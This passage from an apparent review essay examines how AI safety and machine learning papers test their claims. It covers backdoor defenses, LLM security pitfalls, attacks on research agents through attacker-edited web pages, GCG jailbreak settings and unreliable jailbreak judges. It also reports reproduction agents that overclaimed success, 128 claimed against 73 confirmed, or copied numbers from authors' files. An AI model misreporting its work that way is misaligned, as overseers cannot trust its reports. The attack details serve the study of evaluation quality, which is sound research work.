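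The paper is also inconsistent about adaptive attackers. Its introduction says that researchers "almost never" test defenses against attackers who know about the defense, but about 58% of the papers counted considered such an attacker. The 58% figure is more reliable because it matches the weighted average of the separate figures, which are 55% for the 133 papers from AI conferences and 67% for the 48 from security conferences. It is a generous measure, though, because it counts a weak adaptive attack the same as a strong one.

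Reporting rates for clean accuracy are low partly because some defenses only flag suspicious training data or check whether a model has a backdoor. These defenses don't alter the model, so their papers report detection rates instead. The shares of papers that didn't report clean accuracy, about 52% and 61%, therefore overstate how many left out a measurement they needed. The count doesn't show by how much, because it doesn't separate papers where clean accuracy was irrelevant from papers that omitted it even though it was relevant.

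A typical paper compared its defense with five or six others, but the five most common baselines and the five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Such a count favors older methods, because nobody writing in 2021 could have used a baseline from 2023. But 135 of the 181 conference papers appeared in 2023 or later, so many authors could have chosen newer baselines. A defense that beats only methods from 2021 may not improve on the best method available when it was published.

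Backdoor researchers rely on a few familiar datasets, so they can often compare their results on CIFAR-10, but they know less about realistic images. Researchers who study attacks on models that process tables of data, such as fraud detectors, cover more kinds of data but can compare fewer results. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies of such attacks and found that they used 61 datasets, 32 of which appeared in only one study. Twelve studies used a single dataset.

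Apart from the two added defenses, the backdoor count covers only papers from nine conferences and none from journals. Abad and colleagues also don't describe a second reader or any measure of agreement between coders. This matters little for simple facts, such as whether a paper used CIFAR-10, but more for judgments, such as what the authors assumed an attacker would know.

### Running the backdoor defenses again

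Abad and colleagues also ran some of the defenses themselves. The abstract gives the number tested as 16, but other parts of the paper give 15, possibly because their list puts the 16 defenses in 15 rows, with I-BAU and BAN sharing one. They included 13 of the 16 in the main results and tested the other three, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, separately on how well each could identify backdoored models.

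The main experiment used five attacks, four model architectures and three datasets: MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The attacker altered between 0% and 20% of the training data. In total, 2,798 runs finished successfully.

On ImageNet-1K, only one defense, Metasift, succeeded. It reduced the ASR to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between about 66% and 80% on all four architectures. The other defenses left the backdoor working, ruined the model's accuracy or failed to finish. The table shows seven of the 13 defenses, and its CIFAR-100 figures are averages over attacks and architectures.

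| Defense | ASR on CIFAR-100, 1% of data altered | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, same runs | Result on ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | Accuracy collapsed |
| PDB | 36.7% | 64.8% | Did not finish in 10 hours |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | Accuracy near zero |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | Accuracy near zero |
| BadExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | Most attacks still worked |
| AIBD | 0.1% | 2.9% | Did not finish in 10 hours |
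| Metasift | 22.7% | 12.3% | ASR at most 1%, accuracy about 66% to 80% |

AIBD shows why missing clean accuracy figures matter. The model classified only 2.9% of ordinary images correctly, when guessing among 100 classes would get about 1% right, yet AIBD's attack success rate of 0.1% looks nearly perfect on its own. Even with no attack, the model's accuracy after AIBD was 3.6%.

Metasift, the only defense that worked on the large, realistic dataset, nearly destroyed the model on the smaller one. A defense that works on a hard dataset may therefore fail on an easier one, so replacing CIFAR with ImageNet-1K in every paper wouldn't be enough. These results support Abad and colleagues' recommendation to use datasets of varying difficulty.

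These results also suggest a weakness in the re-run. Abad and colleagues used the default settings from each defense's published code, and Metasift's defaults may be unsuitable for CIFAR-100. They considered using defaults the only fair approach, but they acknowledge that it probably made several defenses look worse than they could be. The re-run is good evidence that most of these defenses don't transfer to a new dataset without adjustment, but much weaker evidence that they would fail even with careful adjustment.

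Results also depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced the ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, while the other three architectures are convolutional networks, the older design that most backdoor papers test. Testing Trap and Replace only on DenseNet-121 would not have revealed the problem.

Chance also affected the results. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 configuration ten times. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. Small differences between defenses in a single run, including those in the original papers, are therefore unreliable.

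The re-run can't be used to estimate how many of the 183 defenses would fail on ImageNet-1K, because Abad and colleagues selected defenses that had working public code and were easy to integrate, while trying to cover the main types and favoring recent work. They admit that their selection of methods and settings could be called cherry-picked. They also used five existing attacks and didn't design new ones against each defense, so the re-run has the same gap as the 42% of papers that considered no adaptive attacker.

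Many authors who left out ImageNet-1K may simply have lacked the computing resources to test on it. The successful runs in the experiment took more than 170 days of computing time. With preparation and failed attempts, the project used up the annual allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Some ImageNet-1K runs timed out after 10 or even 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Other authors may have tested on ImageNet-1K, found that their defense failed and not reported the result.

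### Papers on language models

The most careful coding comes from Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*. They searched four security and four software engineering conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024 in which a language model was essential to security research. A keyword search produced more than 1,000 candidates, and they kept 72. Of these, 38 study the security or safety of language models themselves, and the others use language models for tasks such as finding software bugs.

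Evertz and colleagues looked for nine pitfalls. Two people from a team of 15 coded each paper independently, then discussed their disagreements, and a larger group settled the hardest cases. All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, though one pitfall alone affected 62 of them.

Model ambiguity means leaving out details needed to identify the exact model, such as its version. None of the 62 papers discussed the problem. To find out whether it matters, Evertz and colleagues ran the same 16 types of attack against several versions of OpenAI's models, with 1,000 attempts per version. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had an attack success rate of 4.6%, and another had 16.1%. Two papers that both name "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore report very different results for the same attack. These versions are old, but the problem can affect any model that a company updates without changing its name.

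Another of the nine pitfalls, which Evertz and colleagues call the surrogate fallacy, is closer to incomplete testing. Authors test particular models and then draw conclusions about others, often larger ones, without enough evidence. Evertz and colleagues found this pitfall at least partly present in 34 of the 72 papers, and only five of these discussed it. The Sieve team would make this error if it tested two models and claimed to protect language models in general.

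Overall, authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that Evertz and colleagues found in their papers. This is a share of pitfalls, not of papers. It also depends on which pitfalls are on the list, and would be about 21% without model ambiguity, which nobody discussed. Authors acknowledged some problems much more often. Of the 15 papers that relied on labels from a language model without checking them properly, nine acknowledged it.

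Some of the codes are educated guesses. Evertz and colleagues marked a pitfall as "likely present" if it was probable but the paper contained no direct evidence of it. For example, 47 papers had possible data leakage, where a model may have seen the test material during training. In 27 of these, the coders inferred the leakage from circumstances such as when the test data and the model's training data became available. These inferences may well be right, but they are less certain than a finding that a paper omits a version number.

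### Papers on AI agents

Researchers agree less about what to measure in newer work on AI agents. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 studies of systems that search the web and write answers or reports from what they find. They searched security and AI conferences and preprints from January 2023 to September 2026. They included only studies that reported empirical results and stated a threat model or a security goal.

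The 34 studies used more than ten incompatible measures of success. These included how often the agent cited the attacker's page, how far a product rose in a ranking, how much private information leaked and how harmful the final report was. The test collections ranged from a few web pages to more than 70,000. Luo and colleagues conclude that direct comparison is almost impossible.

A single attack can have several plausible success rates. WARP, one of the studies, found that agents retrieved an attacker-edited page in 57% to 76% of research runs but cited it in only 38% to 51% of reports. Neither rate measures how often the attack changed a report's conclusion. A defense could lower one of these rates without affecting the others, so a paper that reports only one could make the defense look much better or worse than it is.

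Fourteen of the 34 studies tested at least one defense, and almost none of the 14 designed an attack specifically against it. This is a smaller share than in the backdoor papers, but the two figures aren't comparable because Abad and colleagues selected papers that proposed defenses, while only five of the 34 studies here proposed one as their main contribution. More than half were primarily about new attacks, and an attack paper can be sound without testing a defense.

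Luo and colleagues use the gaps in these studies to motivate their own new attack, and they don't describe a second coder. Both are reasons for some caution about codes that require judgment, such as which stage of the agent's work an attack targets. The variety of metrics is easier to check, because they name many of the metrics and list the studies they coded.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, found similar problems in research on agents more generally. They reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026, then looked more closely at 22 that had carried out attacks and released at least some code, prompts, data or test scripts. Sixteen of these tested single agents, and six tested several agents working together. Seven tested a defense.

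Baek and colleagues also examined 11 benchmarks for agent security, ten of which tested only single agents. Ten of the 11 benchmarks come from the 22 studies, so this result doesn't independently confirm the pattern in those studies. They say that their counts describe the selected studies and don't establish gaps in the whole field. By requiring public materials, they may have excluded studies that tested defenses or groups of agents but released nothing.

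Many agent studies report an attack success rate (ASR), but they define success differently. Depending on the study, it can mean that the agent wrote prohibited text, chose a malicious tool, revealed information, completed a harmful task or manipulated another agent. These outcomes are not equally serious. An agent that writes that it will delete a file has done much less harm than one that deletes it. Baek and colleagues therefore want researchers to distinguish between attacks that change what the model writes, attacks that change what the agent decides to do, and attacks that cause verified harm outside the agent.

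Two of the studies tested groups of agents connected in different ways, including chains, in which each agent passes messages to the next. In one study, chains were particularly vulnerable to an attacker who tampered with the messages. In the other, they were generally among the arrangements that leaked the least private information. The studies measured different things, so both results could well be right, but a reader looking for the safest arrangement could easily think they disagree.

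### Whether anyone else checked

The counts so far cover what authors tested themselves. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) also looked for checks by other people, as part of an argument for a new code of research practice. This pilot count covers ten papers: four on training models with human feedback, three on red teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpreting what happens inside models, and one on robustness.

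None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. With so few papers, this leaves a lot of uncertainty. Navaie uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating proportions from small samples. When a count finds zero cases among n papers, the upper end of the 95% interval is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For ten papers, this means the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. That follows only if the ten papers are representative and Navaie, who coded them all alone, coded them correctly.

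Of the ten papers, only the four on red teaming, safety evaluation and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, and such tests are the subject of that research. Nine of the ten had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risks, whereas Evertz and colleagues found that authors discussed only 15.7% of pitfalls. The two findings are compatible because Navaie's criterion was deliberately easy to meet, and a paper can discuss its limitations at length but omit the most important ones.

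The result on verification has a more basic problem. Other researchers can usually replicate a study only after it appears, so a paper can hardly cite a replication of its own main claim. It could cite an audit or an external red-team study done before publication, but these are only part of what independent verification normally means. Even if other teams had later replicated all ten studies, Navaie's count could still have been zero.

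Navaie presents the pilot as preliminary, and a larger study is under way. Its preregistered plan is to sample at least 30 papers and have two people code each one. If it also found no cases among 30 papers, the upper end of the interval would fall to about 11%. A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem of timing, because measuring how often other researchers check safety claims would require following each paper forward and looking for later studies that tested it again.

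## How machine learning papers in general choose their comparisons

Gaps like those in safety papers are common elsewhere in machine learning. Researchers in several other subfields have reviewed their own fields' papers and found that they shared few tests, gave their own method a better starting network than its rivals, or claimed improvements too small for the test to detect. If safety papers have only the faults of the wider field, remedies that worked elsewhere may work for them too, but faults that come from having an adversary may need different remedies.

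### Early audits of pruning and metric learning

Pruning means removing parameters from a neural network to make it smaller or faster, ideally without much loss of accuracy. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected 81 papers on pruning, hoping to learn which technique worked best, but found this impossible to determine from the published results. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network architectures, in 195 combinations. The most common combination, the VGG-16 network tested on the ImageNet dataset, appeared in only 22 papers. Two of the 81 papers picked at random would both include it about 7% of the time.

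More than a quarter of the pruning papers that Blalock and colleagues collected compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. Nearly all compared it with three or fewer. These low counts are unlikely to be due to missing papers, because Blalock and colleagues kept adding the pruning papers used as comparisons until there were none left to add.

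Some papers used the same words for different quantities. A "pruned" percentage could mean the share of parameters removed or the share left. Three papers reported different numbers of operations needed to run AlexNet on ImageNet: 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion.

Blalock and colleagues pruned more than 800 networks to see whether the choice of test affected the ranking of methods. On ResNet-18, they chose which parameters to remove either across the whole network or layer by layer. The whole-network method was more accurate when the pruned networks were the same size, but the layer-by-layer method was more accurate when they had the same theoretical speed. For another pair of methods, the ranking reversed when the architecture changed. An author's choice of metric or network could therefore have determined which method won, perhaps without the author knowing it.

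The starting network also affected the results. They trained two networks with the same architecture but different learning rates, then pruned both. The worse pruning method on one network appeared to beat the better method on the other, even when they compared only the change in accuracy. A defense paper that reports only how far the attack success rate (ASR) fell from the undefended model has the same weakness, because some models may be easier to protect than others.

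*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined methods that train a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. Papers in this subfield often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods, but Musgrave and colleagues concluded that the real improvements were "marginal at best".

Part of the apparent progress came from better starting networks. Before any metric learning, the network ResNet50 found a correct nearest match for 48.7% of the images in a standard dataset of birds, compared with 41.1% for the older GoogleNet. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50, compared its results with those of methods running on GoogleNet, and claimed huge gains. Musgrave and colleagues found a setting in the official code for a 2019 paper that the paper didn't mention and that, according to the code's comments, added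 2 points on the bird dataset.

Most of these papers also had no validation set, the separate data normally used to choose settings. The researchers checked accuracy on the test set during training and reported the highest value. One popular metric was misleading because it gave high scores on any dataset with many classes. On a dataset with about 20,000 classes, an untrained network scored 81.2 out of 100.

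Musgrave and colleagues then gave every method the same network and training procedure, and tuned each one by automated search without using the test data. Most of the methods performed about equally well. This is better evidence than a count of missing comparisons, because it shows how the methods performed when compared fairly. Their comparison is also fairer than Abad and colleagues' re-run of backdoor defenses, which used each defense's default settings. The result still depends on one network and one batch size, and some methods might do better with others.

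*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed on several widely used benchmarks that choosing different tasks can significantly change how methods rank. A method may therefore become popular partly because it suits the tasks its field happened to adopt.

Language models had a similar problem before *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 of them in the same way. Until then, the average model had results for 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised this coverage to 96.0%. Both percentages depend on HELM's own list of scenarios, but the project shows that one well-funded team can test most combinations of model and scenario once it has agreed on which to include. Teams with less money may have to predict some of the missing scores instead.

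### How authors can tilt a comparison

Leech and colleagues list more than forty questionable practices in machine learning. Three directly affect comparisons: choosing favorable benchmarks, tuning the baselines too little, and reporting the best of several runs. Some of these are much easier for readers to notice than others.

Readers who know the field can partly detect a favorable choice of benchmarks, because they can see when a standard test is missing. Reported results sometimes reveal an under-tuned baseline. If a new paper reports 60% accuracy for a rival method and that method's own paper reported 70% on the same test, the difference needs an explanation. But this check requires two papers that use the same dataset, network and metric, and the pruning literature had few such pairs.

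A results table doesn't show whether a reported result is the best of several runs. If a method's results are independent and normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of five runs will average about 1.2 points above the method's true mean, and the best of ten about 1.5 points. Blalock and colleagues found that pruning methods often changed accuracy by much less than 1 point, so reporting only the best run could easily decide which method looked better.

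Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented a large example of selective reporting in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The site let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Singh and colleagues could detect the private versions because they had data from the leaderboard, but readers of an ordinary paper have no record of unpublished runs.

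A paper's code can reveal what the paper leaves out. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with their code. Code had been released for 87 of the papers, but the system found code for every result it traced in only 8. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between the method described and the one implemented. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the more serious findings and judged 1.7% of them wrong, or 10.0% if trivial findings also count as errors. The checks make most of the discrepancies credible, but they don't establish how many would change a paper's conclusion. The figure of 8 papers is less certain because the system may have missed existing code.

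### Papers that use a language model as the judge

Outside safety research, researchers often use language models to grade the quality of answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited how they report the results. Anand used five searches, fixed in advance, to find 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, then sampled 320 and had a language model classify 312 of them. Of these, 227 compared AI systems using a model as judge.

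| What the paper disclosed | Share of 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of test items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the authors repeated the evaluation | 19.8% |
| A control for the order of the answers | 15.9% |

The caption of Anand's table gives the number of papers as 92, but the percentages fit the 227 given in the text. For example, 45 of 227 is 19.8%, and no whole number out of 92 gives that figure. Human coders found that a similar share of papers, 16.7%, said whether the authors had repeated the evaluation. The share reporting uncertainty is less settled, and Anand's abstract gives a range of 46% to 67%. Answer order matters only when a judge compares two answers, so the last row understates the share of papers that controlled for it when they needed to.

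Anand also asked whether the improvements claimed in these papers were large enough to detect. When judges score answers one at a time, the error variance of a system's average score has roughly this form:

error variance = A / (items) + B / (judges) + C / (items × judges)

Term A measures how much the systems' relative performance varies from one test item to another, term B measures how much judges disagree about which systems are better, and term C is the remaining noise. Adding test items reduces A and C but not B, so a paper with one judge can't remove the error from judge disagreement by adding items. The smallest difference that a comparison can reliably detect is about 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

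Anand collected 350,000 judgments to estimate these quantities. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability with 80 items, the smallest detectable difference between two systems was 0.54 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand found 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench in the audited papers. All were below 0.54 points, and the median was 0.17.

The 17 improvements may still be real, because a real improvement can be too small for a test to confirm. The threshold may also be somewhat too high, because Anand used a generic scoring guide and a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one. With MT-Bench's own guide, the threshold at 30 items fell from 0.61 to 0.56. A few of the 17 might pass a fairer threshold, but the median improvement is less than a third of the current threshold.

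Asking a judge which of two answers is better reduced the disagreement between judges but introduced a bias toward the answer that came first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points, so if a paper always puts its new system first and the rival second, the order alone could produce much of such a gain. Comparing both systems with a common baseline that always comes second cancels most of the bias, but not all, because the size of the effect differed between systems.

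Jailbreak judges usually give a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer, so neither of Anand's thresholds applies directly to attack success rate (ASR). The underlying problem still applies. For example, some judges mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for compliance.

### What benchmark papers leave out

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that gave results about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The reports had used different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and controls when it stops. After an afternoon of reading, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't decide which report to cite.

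They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on five kinds of information: the exact benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failure. Each item earned 0, 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.38 for eight benchmarks of AI agents and 0.66 for four older, simple question-and-answer benchmarks. None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models.

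Missing cost figures may be related to a practice that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call silent subsetting, which is testing on part of a benchmark without saying so. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and running an agent on all of them can cost thousands of dollars per model. Beyer and colleagues criticize safety papers for similar cuts to lists of prompts.

The averages are rough because one person did all the scoring in a single pass and, for two papers, relied on the abstract and the code repository. Some scores were also debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its scaffold because it tested models directly without one, but another auditor might have marked that item as not applicable. The difference between agent benchmarks and older ones is still plausible, since agent tests have many more settings to report.

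### Reproducing a conference with AI agents

In summer 2026, the AI company Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv invited people to use AI coding agents to reproduce papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They submitted 6,816 logbooks of their experiments, and an AI judge gave a verdict on each claim.

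The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. It found at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Many attempts were inconclusive because materials were missing or the agent ran only a small test, so the rest of the papers didn't necessarily fail.

The contest rules in *Reproducing ICML 2026* (Hugging Face, 2026) encouraged some weak tests. Hugging Face told agents to attempt a reproduction even if a paper had no released code or data. It awarded two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim and one for a "toy" test at reduced scale. An agent could replace the paper's language model with a similar open one and still earn full marks, unless the model itself was the paper's contribution. The participant with the most points had 363 logbooks on the board, or about 19 per day of the contest.

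Some of the toy tests had little to do with the papers being tested. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested a paper about recommending suitable AI agents to users by giving one model five mathematics problems, and used a similar test with ten problems for another paper. Poor results on either test would not have been evidence for or against the paper.

Other verdicts required no experiment. In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations declared all six claims of one paper false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables. One claim was that performance dropped by 45%, but ProCreations calculated a drop of about 26 percentage points, or 35%. If the arithmetic is right, the paper contains a reporting error, but the logbook provides no evidence about whether the paper's experiments would replicate.

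Abid reports that different teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. A reply to a forum post by ProCreations, who came second in the contest, explains one of these conflicts, which concerned a mathematical claim about a range of values. One participant tested the very end of the range and found that the claim failed there. Another tested mostly inside the range, treated a failure near the end as slow convergence, and reported that the claim held. The AI judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own verdict. Two competent testers of a defense against attacks can disagree in the same way if only one tries the case where the defense fails.

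The project found real errors in papers. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, experiments too short to reveal counterexamples, and a method whose code optimized something different from what its theory described. Several authors confirmed problems and started correcting them. But review showed that some claimed falsifications were wrong.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) separated errors in the papers from errors by the agents more carefully. They selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, chose one central result from each, and set in advance how closely a reproduction had to match it. Four AI agents each tried to reproduce every result once. The agents claimed 128 successes in 400 attempts, but another model, which graded their logs and outputs, confirmed 73.

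A language model also sorted the attempts by their main outcome. The last column gives the possible explanations for each kind of failure.

| Outcome | Attempts | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 72 | |
| Ran the right experiment, but the result was too far off | 76 | The paper, the agent or chance |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper | 63 | Mainly the agent |
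| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 | Mainly the agent |
| Measured the wrong model or file | 38 | The agent, or unclear files from the authors |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 | Mainly the agent |
| Could not install the software | 24 | The agent, the release or the hardware |
| Never started, or copied a number from the authors' files | 22 | Mainly the agent |
| No label | 28 | Unknown |

(The labels give 72 successes instead of 73 because the model put one confirmed reproduction under "wrong model or file".)

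At most 76 of the attempts are direct evidence against a paper's result. Salunkhe and colleagues can't give the exact number because they had no human reproductions for comparison, and a result outside the limit could also come from an agent's mistake, a different random seed or different hardware. Some of the other failures may be partly the original authors' fault. In seven papers, for example, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper.

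The agents did worst on papers whose authors had released no code, and the best agent reproduced 15% of these. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort by Raff, who reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. Raff used different papers and standards, but a gap this large suggests that the agents' skill limited the results. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so stronger agents might do better.

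The company SAI ran a separate check on the 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that 92 of them had at least five claims that SAI's agents could check. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers and more than 80% in only 8. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026) also gives the counts of 34 and 8, but out of 105 papers instead of 92, so about 8% or 9% of the papers passed the 80% mark, depending on which total is right.

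Some of these failures clearly came from the papers. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%. Four other papers used models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. Full reproductions are also far too expensive for volunteer reviewers. 机器之心 puts the median cost at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000.

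### Which faults come from having an adversary

On the few practices that researchers have counted in both places, safety papers are not consistently worse than the wider field.

| Practice | Wider machine learning | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods in a typical comparison | Three or fewer (pruning) | Five or six (backdoor defenses) |
| Papers with public code | 87% of a NeurIPS 2025 sample, 62% of ICML 2026 talks | About 80% (backdoor defenses) |
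| Papers that identify the exact model | 39% (the judge model, in Anand's audit) | 14% (the models studied, in the count by Evertz and colleagues) |

These comparisons are only approximate. The pruning papers are older than most of the backdoor papers, and it may be easier to report the version of one judge than of every model studied. Still, the table does not support the idea that safety researchers are unusually careless about baselines or code.

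Papers in both fields also tend to report too few points along a trade-off. Pruning more parameters makes a network smaller but eventually less accurate, so Blalock and colleagues recommend reporting at least five points along this trade-off curve. Most papers in their review reported no more than three, and often just one. A filter such as Sieve has a similar curve, because a stricter threshold stops more attacks but refuses more harmless requests. Suppose Sieve has an ASR of 4% and refuses 10% of harmless requests, while a rival has an ASR of 9% and refuses 2%. With only one point for each, readers can't tell which filter would stop more attacks if both refused the same share of harmless requests.

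Defense papers have to tune their attacks as well as their baselines. If a pruning paper under-tunes its baselines, the comparison is unfair, but the accuracy it reports for its own method may still be correct. A weak attack, however, makes the attack success rate reported for the defense itself too low, even if the paper compares it with no other methods. Researchers who propose a defense therefore have to try hard to make it fail, which few other areas of machine learning require.

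Developers who report the best of several attempts exaggerate how well their new method usually works. But an attacker who can try many times does benefit from the best attempt. A defense paper should therefore average over repeated training runs of the defense but count the attacker's best result within a stated number of tries.

Shared benchmarks can more easily correct the faults that safety papers share with the rest of machine learning than the faults that come from having an adversary. HELM could fill 96% of its grid because it listed all the tests beforehand. ImageNet's pictures also stay the same whatever pruning method someone invents. But an adaptive attack is designed to break a particular defense, so nobody can put it on a fixed list before that defense exists.

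## Experiments that change one testing choice at a time

Two published papers usually differ in many settings, so a count of papers can't show how much any one setting matters. Researchers can measure this by holding a model or defense fixed, changing one part of the test, and seeing how much the result changes.

Changing a testing choice can alter how defenses rank within a single paper only if it moves some defenses' attack success rate (ASR) more than others'.

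### Details of the attack code

Some settings that change the ASR look too minor to mention in a paper. In their position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the GCG attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They varied technical settings on which competent researchers might differ, using the same 100 HarmBench requests each time. They counted a request as a success if any prompt that GCG produced during its search worked.

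| Configuration | ASR | Change from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference setup, with Meta's chat template | 77% | |
| Hugging Face's chat template | 85% | +8 points |
| Character filter from a popular GCG package | 78% | +1 point |
| Filter that permits more characters | 73% | −4 points |
| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% | −6 points |
| No system message | 47% | −30 points |

A chat template is the hidden formatting that marks where each message begins and ends, and a system message contains the developer's instructions to the model. Among the setups with a system message, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. The setups with the lowest and highest ASR differed in both template and compression, and no single change among these setups moved the reference result by more than 8 points.

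With 100 requests, the 95% interval around 77% extends about 8 points each way. Using the same requests in every run makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the smaller differences in the table could still be due to chance. The 30-point drop without a system message is too large for chance to explain.

Many papers' estimates are even less precise. The smallest number of prompts that Beyer and colleagues found was 40. With that many, the interval around an ASR of 50% extends about 15 points each way, which is more than the spread among the setups with a system message.

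An outright mistake can be just as hard to notice. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on an older model, Llama 2 7B, once with code that handled an invisible spacing character correctly and once with code that didn't. The ASR was 91% with the correct code and 63% with the faulty code. The faulty code produced no error message, so a team that made this mistake while testing a defense would report an ASR far too low and have no reason to suspect it.

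Changing the permitted response length had an effect of similar size, shifting the ASR by up to 30% for Mazeika and colleagues. If a phrase-matching judge searches the whole response and the model always picks its most likely next word, allowing more text can only lower the ASR or leave it unchanged. The longer response begins with the same words as the shorter one, so it contains every refusal phrase in the shorter one and perhaps others. In this setup, cutting responses short could make attacks look more successful, and defenses look worse, than letting the model finish.

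HarmBench fixed the length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and replaced the phrase search with a trained classifier whose results depend less on length. Beyer and colleagues found that not all other papers did the same, and that some still fix the amount of text the model generates while others fix the amount the judge reads.

### Changing the judge

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and the classifier from StrongREJECT, a benchmark with a stricter definition of a successful jailbreak. They ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored the same 5,269,564 responses with both judges. As expected, StrongREJECT gave lower ASRs throughout, but the gap varied, by up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 points across models. It varied even among four models all built from Mistral 7B, so subtracting a fixed amount from HarmBench's ASRs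 wouldn't make them comparable with StrongREJECT's.

This experiment can't show which judge was right, because nobody labeled the responses by hand. Human labels were available for two models, though. In the 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, an automated judge found that OpenAI's o1 responded safely to about 87.5% of harmful prompts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 78.9%. Beyer and colleagues, who estimated these figures from a chart, calculated that the difference was significant (p = 0.004). Human reviewers put the models at 92% and 90%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.38). The judge had underrated both models, but Claude by more, which widened the gap from 2 points to nearly 9.

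*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested judges against a much larger set of human labels. The researchers picked 100 HarmBench requests at random and tried five attack methods, including simply asking, on four open models. StrongREJECT's judge screened the responses, and people labeled only those it flagged as harmful. They rated each response from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful, and considered whether the model was trying to comply, even if its answer wouldn't have worked. The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves, and an outside service labeled another 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the service's assignments and found 95% agreement on which responses were harmful.

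StrongREJECT's judge flagged 6,642 responses in this sample as successful attacks, but the labelers considered only 1,437 of them, or about 22%, harmful. The paper prints 78% next to this count, but two percentages were probably swapped, since the paper also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common.

The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Changing a judge's threshold didn't fix the low accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

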